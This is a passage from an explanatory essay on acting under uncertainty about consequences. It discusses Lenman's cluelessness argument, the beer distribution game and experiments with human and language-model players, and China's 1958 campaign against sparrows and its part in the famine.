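| 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 98% |

Burch-Brown notes that such reasoning works only for events that behave as if they had a stable probability distribution, as dice throws do, and that exactly which events these are is disputed. The table also depends on the hidden effects having a mean of exactly zero, because over many acts accidental effects average out but any overlooked systematic effect accumulates. If the hidden effects averaged −2 per act, each act would do harm in expectation, and four million of them would be 98% likely to do harm in total.

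Shiller argues that the accidental effects of a single act may be much smaller than Lenman supposes. If some events are matters of real chance, so that nothing beforehand settles how they turn out, an act changes the probabilities of a huge number of possible futures instead of selecting one. To show how an early influence can fade, Shiller describes two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails just as often. You toss one of them, and whenever it lands against its bias you switch to the other. After a hundred tosses, the result of the last toss matches the bias of the first coin just under 51% of the time. In the same way, Richard's mercy may have made it possible for Hitler himself to be born while hardly changing the probability that somebody like him would come to power. This reply works only if physics contains real chances that regularly affect human affairs,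 which Shiller finds plausible but leaves open.

### What would have happened otherwise

In his premises, Lenman compares what followed from Richard's sparing Angie with what would have followed from killing her. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about what would have followed. Suppose you helped an old lady when you could have gone to the pub. If the world contains real chances, it is not true of any particular ticket that it would have won the next lottery had you gone to the pub. Nor is it true of any particular sperm that it would have fertilised the egg in a later conception.

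Even if determinism is true, "going to the pub" may not settle what would follow, because it covers arriving at many slightly different moments, and arriving one millisecond later might lead to a very different history. A consequentialist could specify the act down to the millisecond, but nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. Even if God told you which millisecond would lead to the best future, you couldn't use the information. Some philosophers hold that there is always a fact about exactly what would have happened, even though people cannot know it. Hájek finds this hard to believe, because nothing in the actual world would make such a fact true.

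Hájek's remedy is to define the right act as the one with the highest expected value, using either objective chances or the agent's own probabilities. The chances hardly depend on the exact millisecond at which the agent acts. If you drop balls through a board full of pegs, you cannot predict where any one of them will land, but if you move the release point to the left, the heap at the bottom moves left too. Hájek thinks donating to Oxfam and going on a killing spree differ in this way, so we can be almost certain which has the higher expected value. The comparison is persuasive because the pegs affect balls from both release points alike. Greaves and Yim disagree about whether history does the same to the consequences of two different acts.

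### The criterion and the decision procedure

A consequentialist who accepts Hájek's definition rejects step 4 of Lenman's argument, so the conclusion no longer follows. One who keeps actual consequences as the criterion of rightness can still recommend expected value as a decision procedure. Lenman objects that the only reason to recommend it would be that it produces the best actual results, and nobody can know whether it does. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this objection does not apply to someone who adopts expected value as the criterion of rightness, perhaps because they think it better reflects what morality is about.

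Others accept this ignorance and still defend the actual-consequence criterion. In *The Journal of Ethics*, Slater discusses the option of admitting that people seldom know whether they act rightly while denying that this counts against the theory. Chappell argues that we have to settle what matters before asking whether we can find out how to achieve it. If people had no idea how to do good, that would be sad, but it would not mean that doing good is unimportant.

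Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with philosophical scepticism. Nobody can prove that the external world isn't an illusion, but few people conclude that it doesn't exist, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble a consequentialist no more than scepticism should. The comparison is imperfect because a sceptic raises a remote possibility, whereas most people in this debate agree that the vast unforeseen effects are real.

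Anyone who accepts this ignorance and holds that actual consequences alone make acts right must also admit to hardly knowing whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Slater notes that the theory can still be applied to "closed scenarios", invented cases that rule out any long chain of effects, but no real decision is like that. Judged by expected value, Hitler's act was plainly wrong, because he could foresee the killing and had no reason to expect anything good enough to outweigh it. Lenman's argument is therefore a serious problem for the actual-consequence criterion and a much smaller one for the expected-value criterion.

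### Following rules

Two kinds of consequentialist would tell Richard not to calculate. Two-level consequentialists use general rules only as a decision procedure for everyday life, while rule consequentialists make the rules part of the criterion of right and wrong. According to Hooker, an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. The two views disagree when breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it. A rule consequentialist would say that breaking it is wrong, whereas a two-level consequentialist would say that breaking it is right, though a person with good habits would probably keep it anyway.

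Both views replace a forecast about one act with a forecast about what happens when people generally behave in a certain way, and there is at least some evidence about that. People know a good deal about what life is like where armed men kill villagers freely. A bandit with a rule against such killing would not need to foresee Angie's descendants in the twentieth century, which nobody could have done.

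The evidence soon runs out for finer questions. *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions* extends Lenman's challenge to rule consequentialism, using a case from Derek Parfit. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and you can save the child only by crushing a stranger's toe without his consent. Most people feel that you may. Rule consequentialists defend their theory largely by showing that it fits such intuitions better than its rivals do. But if the theory is true, whether you may crush the toe depends on the effects of a whole society accepting one rule rather than another. Hardly anyone who has the intuition knows anything about those effects, so the intuition is no evidence for the theory.

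Hooker's use of expected value requires only a forecast based on available evidence, but it is unclear whose probabilities the forecast should use. If each person uses their own, two people who seem to disagree about the toe are only talking about different calculations. If everyone must use those of a well-informed and careful reasoner, ordinary people do not know what they are. This argument threatens act consequentialists less, because they tend to rest their case on abstract principles, such as that it is better to do more good than less. They need only show that some workable decision procedure supports most of ordinary morality. A planner who turns to rules to cope with ignorance therefore does better with the two-level view.

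### Whether other moral theories escape

Lenman suggests that non-consequentialists should ordinarily not treat invisible consequences as a moral concern. Chappell responds with a thought experiment in which the gods tell you that opening a magic box will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, but you can't know which. You have no reason either to open the box or to leave it shut, but it would be strange, and rather callous, not to care what happens.

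Greaves and Hájek hold that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Deontologists believe that people have duties, such as keeping promises, that do not depend only on results, but most accept that a promise may be broken when keeping it would be disastrous. John Rawls, who was not a consequentialist, wrote that a doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". Virtue ethicists, who start from the character of a good person, also need forecasts, because a charitable surgeon has to ask whether the operation will help the patient. Contractualists ask which principles people could reasonably reject. They accept that a principle's social effects can count against it, and ordinary people know little about those effects.

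If a deontologist counted actual consequences, however remote, when deciding whether a promise should give way, then by Lenman's reasoning keeping almost any promise might prove disastrous, and so might breaking it. The natural solution is to count only the consequences that people can expect, but consequentialists can do the same. Deontologists are better placed when a duty determines what to do without any forecast. Without knowing anything about Angie's descendants, a deontologist can say that Richard had a duty not to kill her. But a deontologist deciding which of two burning villages to help first, with no special duty to either, would need the same forecasts as a consequentialist if they wanted to do the most good.

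## The beer distribution game and delayed feedback

Richard could not have traced the effects of his mercy over a hundred generations, but people also choose badly when the effects arrive within weeks. In the beer distribution game, most teams run up costs many times higher than they need to, even though the players know the rules that produce those costs and everyone on a team wants the same thing.

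The game is a role-playing exercise that MIT developed more than half a century ago to teach management students. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, each of the four players decides only how many cases to order (or, at the factory, to brew). A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes a customer but cannot yet ship costs $1, according to Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Every player puts a dollar in a kitty, and the team with the lowest total cost takes it.

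Each player starts with 12 cases of beer. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the game ends.

### Why orders grow along the chain

Some of the growth comes from sensible behaviour. A retailer who sells four cases a week and waits four weeks for deliveries needs 16 cases on their way. When her sales double she needs 32, so she orders eight to replace that week's sales and, just once, another 16. Her order jumps from 4 to 24. The wholesaler, who also waits four weeks, sees only the order. If he takes 24 to be the new weekly rate, he needs 96 cases on their way instead of 16, and he orders 24 + 80 = 104. The next week the retailer orders 8, and the wholesaler has far too much beer coming.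 The tendency of orders to swing more widely at each stage further from the customer is called the bullwhip effect.

Players make the problem worse by failing to account for beer they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler's regular orders match her sales, but her stock is 10 cases below her target. She orders 10 extra cases. A week later they haven't arrived, so the gap is still 10, and she orders 10 more.

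| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cases ordered | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra cases arriving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stock compared with target | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |

She receives 40 cases to fill a gap of 10, and the surplus costs her $15 a week. Sterman compares her to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. If she had subtracted the cases already on order from the gap, she would have ordered 10 extra cases in week 1 and none after that. In practice, a player who sees a surplus building up also cuts her regular orders. Those cuts also take four weeks to affect her stock, so she may keep cutting until she runs short again.

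### Sterman's experiment

In an experiment published in *Management Science* in 1989, Sterman collected the records of 48 games over four years. The 192 players were business executives and students at MIT's management school. They kept their accounts by hand, and Sterman threw out the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The discarded games tended to have slightly wilder swings and higher costs, so the remaining sample makes the players look a little better than they were.

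The average team's costs were $2,028, against a benchmark of $204. The lowest possible cost is too hard to calculate, so Sterman set the benchmark by simulating a simple ordering rule with its best settings and only the information that players had. A perfect team would do at least as well as that rule, so the tenfold gap may understate how far teams fell short of the best possible result. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but on average retailers' orders peaked at 15, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. Factory orders peaked around week 20, long after the only change in customer demand.

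Sterman then estimated the rule that each player seemed to follow:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × cases on their way)

Orders cannot go below zero, and stock counts as negative when a player owes beer. The number α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the beer on its way that the player takes into account. In the benchmark both are 1. The wholesaler in the table above has an α of 1 and a β of 0. Sterman's players averaged 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β, so on average they counted only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

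Two factories illustrate the difference β makes. The player at the Grizzly brewery closed 65% of the gap each week and ignored the beer already on its way. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock and almost no orders to fill. At the Suds brewery, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the player counted all the beer on its way and closed 35% of the gap each week. That factory's orders swung less than the orders it received.

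Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that climbed to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They blamed their losses on the customers and said they would have done better with better forecasts. Some refused to believe the real figures. Sterman argues that even someone with a perfect forecast would order too much if they ignored the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received.

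### Known demand and practice

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested the players' excuse. They told 44 business students that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and kept this written on a board in front of them throughout the game. In that setting, once stocks have settled, each player's best policy is to order exactly what the next player down the chain has just ordered. Orders would then vary no more at the factory than at the retailer.

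The variance of orders rose in 82% of the steps from one player to the next. All 44 students gave less weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received than to beer in stock. On average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case on its way reduced it by only 0.03. In an informal repeat with logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, 15 of 16 had the same bias, although their orders swung less.

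In another experiment, Croson and Donohue let 44 other students see everyone's stock on a chart.

| Average variance of orders | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand known | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Demand known, all stocks visible | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |

The chart helped the distributors and factories, even though 42 of these 44 students still gave too little weight to the supply line. Croson and Donohue think the chart helped players far from the customer understand why a large order had come in, so they overreacted less.

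Sterman doubted that experience would help much, because players who blame the customers have no reason to change their own ordering. Fu and Gonzalez were more hopeful in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, for which 20 people played the distributor for 20 rounds of 52 weeks each, with a computer in the other three roles. The average cost fell from 372 in round 1 to 153 in round 11 and 91 in round 20. Half the participants thought aloud in those rounds, and by the end they mentioned the supply line about three times as often as at the start. When Fu and Gonzalez removed the irrelevant figures from the screen for 20 new players, the average cost in the first round was only 218, though by the last round the two groups' costs were about equal.

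So people can learn to handle the delay. But these players had an easier task than Sterman's players, because the computer passed orders up the chain without amplifying them. They also made over a thousand decisions in a system whose structure stayed the same. A government that sets the number of places at medical schools might wait ten years to see the result of each decision, and a minister might see only a few such results in a career, if any.

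### From the game to real planning

Sterman attributes the trouble in real markets to nobody being able to see the whole supply line, not to managers forgetting their own firm's orders. Each developer knows how many offices it is building but may not know how many its rivals have started, so a shortage can lead to a glut. Sterman adds that between 1947 and 1987, the standard deviation of American output around its trend was 10% for materials and 6% for consumer goods. This difference fits the bullwhip effect, though many other things affect output over forty years.

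The game is uncomfortable for a welfare maximiser because it goes badly even though no player is selfish or reckless and there is no shock after week 5. A ministry makes the wholesaler's mistake, with a much longer delay, if it adds medical-school places in every year of a doctor shortage without counting the students already in training.

The game avoids two difficulties that most planners face. First, it has a known standard of good play, so researchers can tell a team that it spent ten times what it needed to, whereas a ministry rarely has anything to compare its results with. Second, its objective is correct by definition because only cost matters in the game, so it cannot test what happens when planners pursue the wrong goal.

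### Language models as players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each of the four roles to an AI agent built on a large language model. In the best set-up, the agents' average cost over 20 weeks was 652, which was 80% below the 3,207 averaged by student teams at Georgia Tech. However, a few disastrous teams greatly raised the students' average. Compared with the median team's cost of 1,735, the saving would be about 62%, and the best team's cost was 696. The main text names the model in the best set-up as Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix tables name it as Qwen2.5 3B.

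An average also doesn't show how much the agents' results varied. Long and colleagues ran each model through a 25-week game 30 times, with the same customers and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The differences between runs were small at the retailer and grew both up the supply chain and from week to week. They persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so they came from the agents' own decisions. Asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable policy for managing stock, so a vote among their answers mostly repeats the same mistakes.

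They also prove that small random differences must grow in a simplified chain. Suppose each player keeps θ weeks' worth of expected demand in stock and on order, and updates the expectation every week by giving the latest order a weight of λ. Then over n stages the variance of orders grows by a factor of at least Γⁿ, where

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. Random variation in the retailer's orders has then grown at least 36-fold when it reaches the factory, three stages up. The players in this model count every case on its way, so the growth comes entirely from their reading too much into each order, as the wholesaler did when he ordered 104 cases. (The proof lets orders go below zero, which real orders cannot do.)

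This instability can mislead researchers as well as firms. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a pilot study from November, tested three small reasoning models in a similar chain, with and without a fire at the supplier. All of them amplified demand, partly because they ordered in batches. Customers bought about 12 units per period, give or take 3, but two of the models ordered nothing in roughly half of their decisions and then made up for it with large orders. When Amar reran the fire scenario with the same model and the same customers, the variance of the supplier's orders relative to customer demand rose from 8 to 134 in one case. The fire seemed to make the factory's orders about six times as variable in one set of runs and to make almost no difference in the other. Some requests to the models also failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. Each condition had only three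 demand sequences, too few to conclude much about any one model's response to the fire. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) uses a version of the game in which fixed rules control the other three roles, which at least removes the variation caused by several agents reacting to one another.

### Whether the agents count the supply line

Language models have some of the same trouble as people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that its agents consistently gave too little weight to stock already on its way. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats Croson and Donohue's experiment with visible stocks, using language models. The Llama and Qwen models mostly failed to use the extra information. With GPT-4, orders became steadier at the retailer and wholesaler but sometimes swung wildly at the distributor and factory, the roles that had benefited most when students played.

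Newer models do better on this point, though not all of them. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) tested four recent models in a supply chain whose importer received its goods through a port. It compared each model with a simple rule of ordering enough every day to bring stock, including goods in transit, back to a fixed target.

| Model | Share of supply line counted | Cost above the simple rule, port open | Rise in expected cost due to typhoon warnings |
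|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 77% | 16% |

Without a typhoon, orders varied less than customer demand at every stage of all four chains, so there was no bullwhip effect. Costs were still higher than under the simple rule. Opus counted most of its supply line but still did much worse than the rule, mainly because it held too much stock.

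The agents' costs rose when they were warned that the port might close, although for Terra and Sol the rise was small enough to be chance, given that Joo and colleagues used only ten demand sequences. The agents learned on day 11 that the port had a 50% chance of closing on day 17, and on day 15 this was updated to 70% or 30%. Someone who makes the best use of information cannot lose from a warning on average, because they can always ignore it. The simple rule saved about 1% when the importer alone stocked up slightly.

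Delay accounts for part of the damage. Goods took four days to reach the importer, so only orders from days 11 and 12 could get through before the port closed. Sonnet placed 27% of its extra orders during the warning period on those two days, and Terra placed 51%. While the port was shut, Sonnet's importer ordered even more, although none could arrive until the port reopened. Retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, and in the Sonnet chain this drained the importer while it could not restock. All four models ran with low reasoning effort and one wording of the instructions, so other settings might give better results.

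### Limiting orders and training the agents

A firm can limit the harm without improving its agents' judgment. Long and colleagues capped what each agent could spend over the whole game at twice total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B, the average cost fell by 22%, the highest cost fell by 45%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average.

The wholesaler who ignores her supply line shows why such a limit works. Suppose she may order at most four extra cases a week. She still reorders every week until her stock recovers, but she orders 22 extra cases in total instead of 40 and ends up with a surplus of 12 instead of 30. However, her stock reaches its target in week 7 instead of week 5, and if customers really had started buying much more, the limit would have kept them waiting. Long and colleagues could set a sensible cap because they knew what total demand would be, but a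 real firm would have to guess. Such a cap differs from the cautious policy that economists derive from a formula for setting interest rates, and it is a less complete remedy for an agent whose objective is wrong.

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B further on simulated games with random demand. The four roles shared one model, which learned from all their results. After training, each role played separately with only local information. In the standard game, which was not part of the training, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the highest from 2,847 to 1,353, while the standard deviation fell to 13% of the average. Adding a cap to the trained model brought little further improvement.

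When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They take this as evidence that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole system. But the most successful version of the shared training also rewarded each order based on the later costs of the role that placed it, so the advantage may have come from sharing one model, which had seen the game from all four positions. Either way, a firm that wants to train agents like this needs data from its suppliers and customers, who may not want to share it. The firm can cap its own orders without their cooperation.

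## China's campaign against sparrows

Unlike players in the beer game, who do badly despite knowing all the rules of the system they manage, Chinese planners in the 1950s worked from an incomplete causal model. They tried to save grain by killing the sparrows that ate it, but did not account for the crop pests that sparrows also ate. The campaign probably worsened the deadliest famine on record.

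Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell the history in *Campaigning for Extinction*. In 1955, while the government was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, Mao Zedong heard from farmers that sparrows damaged their crops. He put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate within seven years, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats, which spread disease.

The killing began in earnest in spring 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise and collectivise the country rapidly. Millions of state employees and volunteers tore down nests, broke eggs and shot at birds with slingshots. They also beat pots and pans to keep sparrows from landing until the birds dropped from exhaustion. Some birds took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing. A crowd surrounded the embassy and drummed for two days, after which the Poles needed shovels to clear away the dead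 sparrows.

The usual estimate is that people killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959. According to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), researchers treat that figure with considerable scepticism because local officials had political reasons to report large numbers. But sparrows did disappear from most of the country.

In 1959 insects spread through the countryside and stripped the leaves from trees in the cities. That November the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on the costs and benefits of sparrows, with detailed data on their diet. In March 1960 Mao called off the killing and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues found it hard to confirm the purchase.

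### The missing link

Suppose, with invented figures, that sparrows eat 3% of a harvest and insects eat 5%. Killing all the sparrows would save the full 3% only if the insects still ate 5%, but they could eat more with no sparrows to eat them. Sparrows live mostly on grain and other farm produce in winter, but in spring and summer insects make up as much as 70–80% of the diet of young birds. In this example, killing the sparrows increases the harvest only if insects then eat less than 8% of it.

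It could easily rise by more. Suppose a pest population would grow by 5% a day without predators, but predators eat 5% of it a day, so it stays level. If half the predators die, the rest eat only 2.5% a day, and the pest population grows by 2.5% a day. After 90 days it is 1.025⁹⁰, or about nine, times as large. The figures in this table are illustrative too.

| Share of predators lost | Daily growth of pests | Pests after 90 days (start = 1) |
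|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 9.2 |
| All | 5% | 81 |

If damage rises in proportion to the number of pests, losing a tenth of the predators cancels nearly all of the 3% gain. A planner who inspects the fields while the predators are there will see low, steady insect damage and may wrongly conclude that insects hardly matter.

The table exaggerates, since real pests run out of food and other predators eat more when prey is plentiful. Ecologists often start from the Lotka–Volterra model, which lets both populations change:

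dx/dt = rx − αxy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

Here x is the number of pests and y the number of predators. The pests multiply at rate r, and α is the rate at which each predator eats them. β determines how many new predators result from the pests eaten, and predators die at rate D. Pest numbers hold steady when y = r/α. If some predators die, the pests multiply, and the extra food then lets the predators recover. The two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles. In China, people kept killing the sparrows, which prevented this recovery.

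Frank and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times, removing only 1% to 20% of the predators because sparrows were not the only animals eating pests. Crop damage rose by up to 40%, and the harvest losses they had estimated from historical records fell well within the simulated range. They had no measurements from China around 1960 and took their parameter ranges from other uses of the model. The simulation makes losses of that size plausible, but it isn't evidence that killing sparrows caused them.

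### Measuring the damage

Frank and colleagues compared 610 rural counties. Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so they used recent bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation to score how suitable each county was for sparrows. The most suitable counties had the most to lose when the birds disappeared. Officials at the time had inflated harvest figures, so the researchers instead used county gazetteers, local histories that mostly date from the 1990s.

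They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much harvests changed after 1957 in counties with high and low scores. This removes the effects of lasting differences between counties, such as better soil, and of shocks that hit all counties equally. The method assumes that without the campaign, harvests in the two groups would have changed similarly. In the years before 1958, harvests in high-scoring counties were not already declining relative to the others.

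After 1957, counties with higher scores fell behind. For each standard deviation higher a county scored, its rice harvest fell by an extra 5.3% of the average and its wheat harvest by an extra 8.7%. Counties in the upper half lost 8,130 tons more rice a year than those in the lower half, about 14% of an average county's harvest. The gap did not close until around 1964 and 1965.

Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less harm. Their output did not fall in areas where sparrows had been common, and by 1962–65 it had risen sharply there. This fits the idea that insects did the damage, because a general breakdown of farming should have hurt sweet potatoes too. This evidence is not conclusive, because after 1960 the government let farmers grow sweet potatoes for their own use, and the hungriest counties had the most reason to plant them. Also, only 206 counties had data on the crop.

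Scaling up to the whole country, Frank and colleagues attribute the loss of about 27 million tons of rice and wheat to the campaign, or 19.6% of the national shortfall during the famine. Other reasonable assumptions give shares from about 13% to 26%. In 1960, the worst year, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6% of that year's average death rate. Using the yearly estimates for 1959 to 1961, they attribute nearly two million deaths to the campaign, about 6.5% of the famine's total. Estimates of that total range from 16.5 to 45 million.

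Officials who were zealous about killing sparrows may also have been zealous about other Great Leap Forward policies that ruined harvests. Using habitat scores instead of reported killings helps address this problem, because the scores depend on climate, which officials' zeal could not affect. Across provinces, reported killings had little correlation with persecution of "rightists" or growth in steel production. They did correlate with participation in communal dining, mostly because of three provinces. The main pattern also held when the researchers controlled for population and how well each crop suited the county, removed extreme values, or used only counties with complete records for 1955–62, though some estimates became less precise in the most demanding versions. To check the scoring method, they applied it to 518 bird species in the United States, where trained observers count birds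 along fixed routes, and found that higher scores went with more birds.

The weakest step in the causal chain is the role of insects, which is inferred from the crops and from contemporary accounts because no systematic records of pest outbreaks exist for those years. The death toll is also less certain than the crop loss. When Frank and colleagues pooled the years 1958 to 1961, they could not distinguish the effect of the habitat score on deaths from zero, though a simpler comparison of the upper and lower halves gave a clear 5.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year. Both national totals assume that a county with a score of zero lost nothing. If locusts bred in counties suited to sparrows and flew elsewhere, the true losses were larger.

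### Quotas that rose as harvests fell

Fewer people might have died from the crop losses if the state had taken less grain from the worst-affected counties. The state collected a quota of grain from each county and redistributed it. Frank and colleagues found that in the counties best suited to sparrows, quotas rose relative to those elsewhere just as harvests fell, and did not come down until 1961. This was probably because the government believed its own forecast that killing sparrows would save grain, and so expected the counties that had lost the most sparrows to have the most grain to spare. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin still maintained that crop yields had been growing steadily thanks to the campaign.

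For example, a hypothetical county that harvests 100 tons and hands over 25 keeps 75. If the harvest falls by 10% to 90 tons and the quota rises to 30, the county keeps 60 tons, 20% less than before.

A working procurement system would contain a balancing loop, in which local officials report a bad harvest, the government lowers the quota, and people keep enough to eat. But local officials sent inflated reports to Beijing, and according to VoxDev the government went on exporting food while people starved. Taking more grain from a county with a failing harvest may also have started a reinforcing loop, since starving people cannot farm well, although nobody has measured how much this mattered here.

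The timing of the losses and deaths suggests that quotas were important. Sparrow country suffered its largest relative losses of rice in 1960 and 1961 and of wheat in 1961. Its extra deaths were concentrated in 1960, when its procurement rate had risen most relative to other counties. In 1961, when the government began sending grain to rural areas in need, the national death rate fell even though harvests remained poor. Frank and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that killing sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the misguided quotas. Many of the two million people probably died because of both the sparrow killing and the quotas, so it would be a mistake to subtract them from the deaths that other historians attribute to procurement.

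### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Biologists did foresee the damage to crops. Zhu Xi, a well-known biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected before the campaign started. He cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744 and had to import birds to replace them after outbreaks of pests. He also pointed to cities in the United States and Australia that had brought in sparrows to control insects. He asked for more research before anyone decided whether the birds did more harm than good.

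That request suggests that Zhu did not know how large the effect would be. A biologist could not have predicted two million deaths either, because they depended on how the state would set its quotas. But a planner who maximises expected value doesn't need a precise forecast to take a warning seriously. Suppose that killing the sparrows gains 3% of the harvest if Zhu is wrong and loses 9% if he is right. The campaign then has a negative expected value whenever the chance that he is right exceeds 25%. Calling the result unforeseeable would therefore excuse Mao too easily. He did not intend the result, but his position was like Bob's with the rotten meat if someone had told Bob to smell the meat first.

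Robert Merton's 1936 list of reasons why actions have unanticipated consequences helps identify the mistake. He listed ignorance; error, such as assuming that a habit that worked before will work again; an immediate interest so strong that people neglect later effects; basic values that require an act whatever its consequences; and predictions that change the behaviour they describe.

Ignorance fits the farmers' complaint of 1955, but it fits the decision of 1958 poorly, because by then scientists had explained the danger. The calculation was wrong because it counted the grain that sparrows ate but left out the insects they ate. Immediate interest seems the best explanation for why this error survived, since the leadership wanted much larger harvests within a few years. The case also resembles Merton's last category, the self-defeating prediction. The prediction of bigger harvests raised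 the quotas, which made its failure deadlier, though it did not defeat itself by changing what farmers grew.

The cause of the failure matters because more research corrects only ignorance and some kinds of error. China had researchers with relevant knowledge, but no one had the power to make Mao wait for them.

### How often policies backfire

The sparrow campaign is famous because it went so badly, and famous failures are a biased sample. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases of foreign species to control pests, 700 achieve nothing, 280 succeed and 20 do serious harm. If people remember every disaster but only one success in ten, they remember 20 disasters and 28 successes. Disasters then make up 42% of the releases they remember, but only 2% of all releases.

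A planner considering a new release should therefore look for the rates of success and harm across the whole class, counting every release. The moth that cleared Australia's prickly pear would count once, and so would the cane toad, which Australians introduced to control pests in sugar cane and which became a pest itself. Such a count can understate harm, because a release whose side effects nobody looked for will be recorded as harmless. The size of the harm also matters. If each success in the invented example is worth +10 and each disaster −200, the average release is worth (0.28 × 10) − (0.02 × 200) = −1.2, so the releases do more harm than good despite the low disaster rate.

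Choosing the right class is also hard. Killing off a common native predator is unlike introducing a new one. Frank and colleagues cite closer parallels, including research that links the loss of vultures in India to higher human mortality and the decline of amphibians in Central America to more malaria. These cases are also a selected sample, since economists tend to study a disappearance when they already suspect it mattered. The Chinese campaign also targeted flies, mosquitoes and rats, and there is no comparable evidence that killing them hurt harvests.

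The economist Albert Hirschman thought people claimed to see backfires far more often than they occur. In a 1988 lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he traced two centuries of what he called the perversity thesis, the claim that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. Edmund Burke used it against the French Revolution. Critics of England's Poor Laws argued that relief created the poverty it was meant to relieve, and Charles Murray made much the same case against American welfare programmes in 1984. Hirschman grouped perversity with futility, the claim that a reform will change nothing, and jeopardy, the claim that it will endanger something else of value. He considered all three typical of reactionaries, though *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) notes that the left uses them too.

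One of Hirschman's targets was Jay Forrester, who pioneered the computer simulation of social systems, the field Sterman works in. Forrester had written in 1971 that the human mind is poorly adapted to understanding systems with many feedback loops, and that programmes sometimes produce the reverse of what people want. Hirschman saw this as a modern version of divine providence, punishing anyone who tried to improve society. That is unfair to the method, which can also show when an intervention will work. But people who have just learned about feedback loops are likely to overestimate how often interventions backfire.

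Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but argued that they are an extreme case. Some side effects are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. People are unlikely, for example, to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Often a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but they are still likely to reduce deaths. Hirschman had also studied the records of a 1936 Colombian land reform that, according to most local accounts, had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. He concluded that the law had done a good deal of good.

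Individual cases, including these and the sparrow campaign, cannot show how often policies backfire. Hirschman's better argument is that officials usually make policy in small, repeated steps. They see what happened last year and adjust, so they have a good chance of catching a policy that does the opposite of what they want. But the sparrow campaign went ahead across the whole country at once, under officials who had reason to hide bad results.

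### Trials and reversible steps

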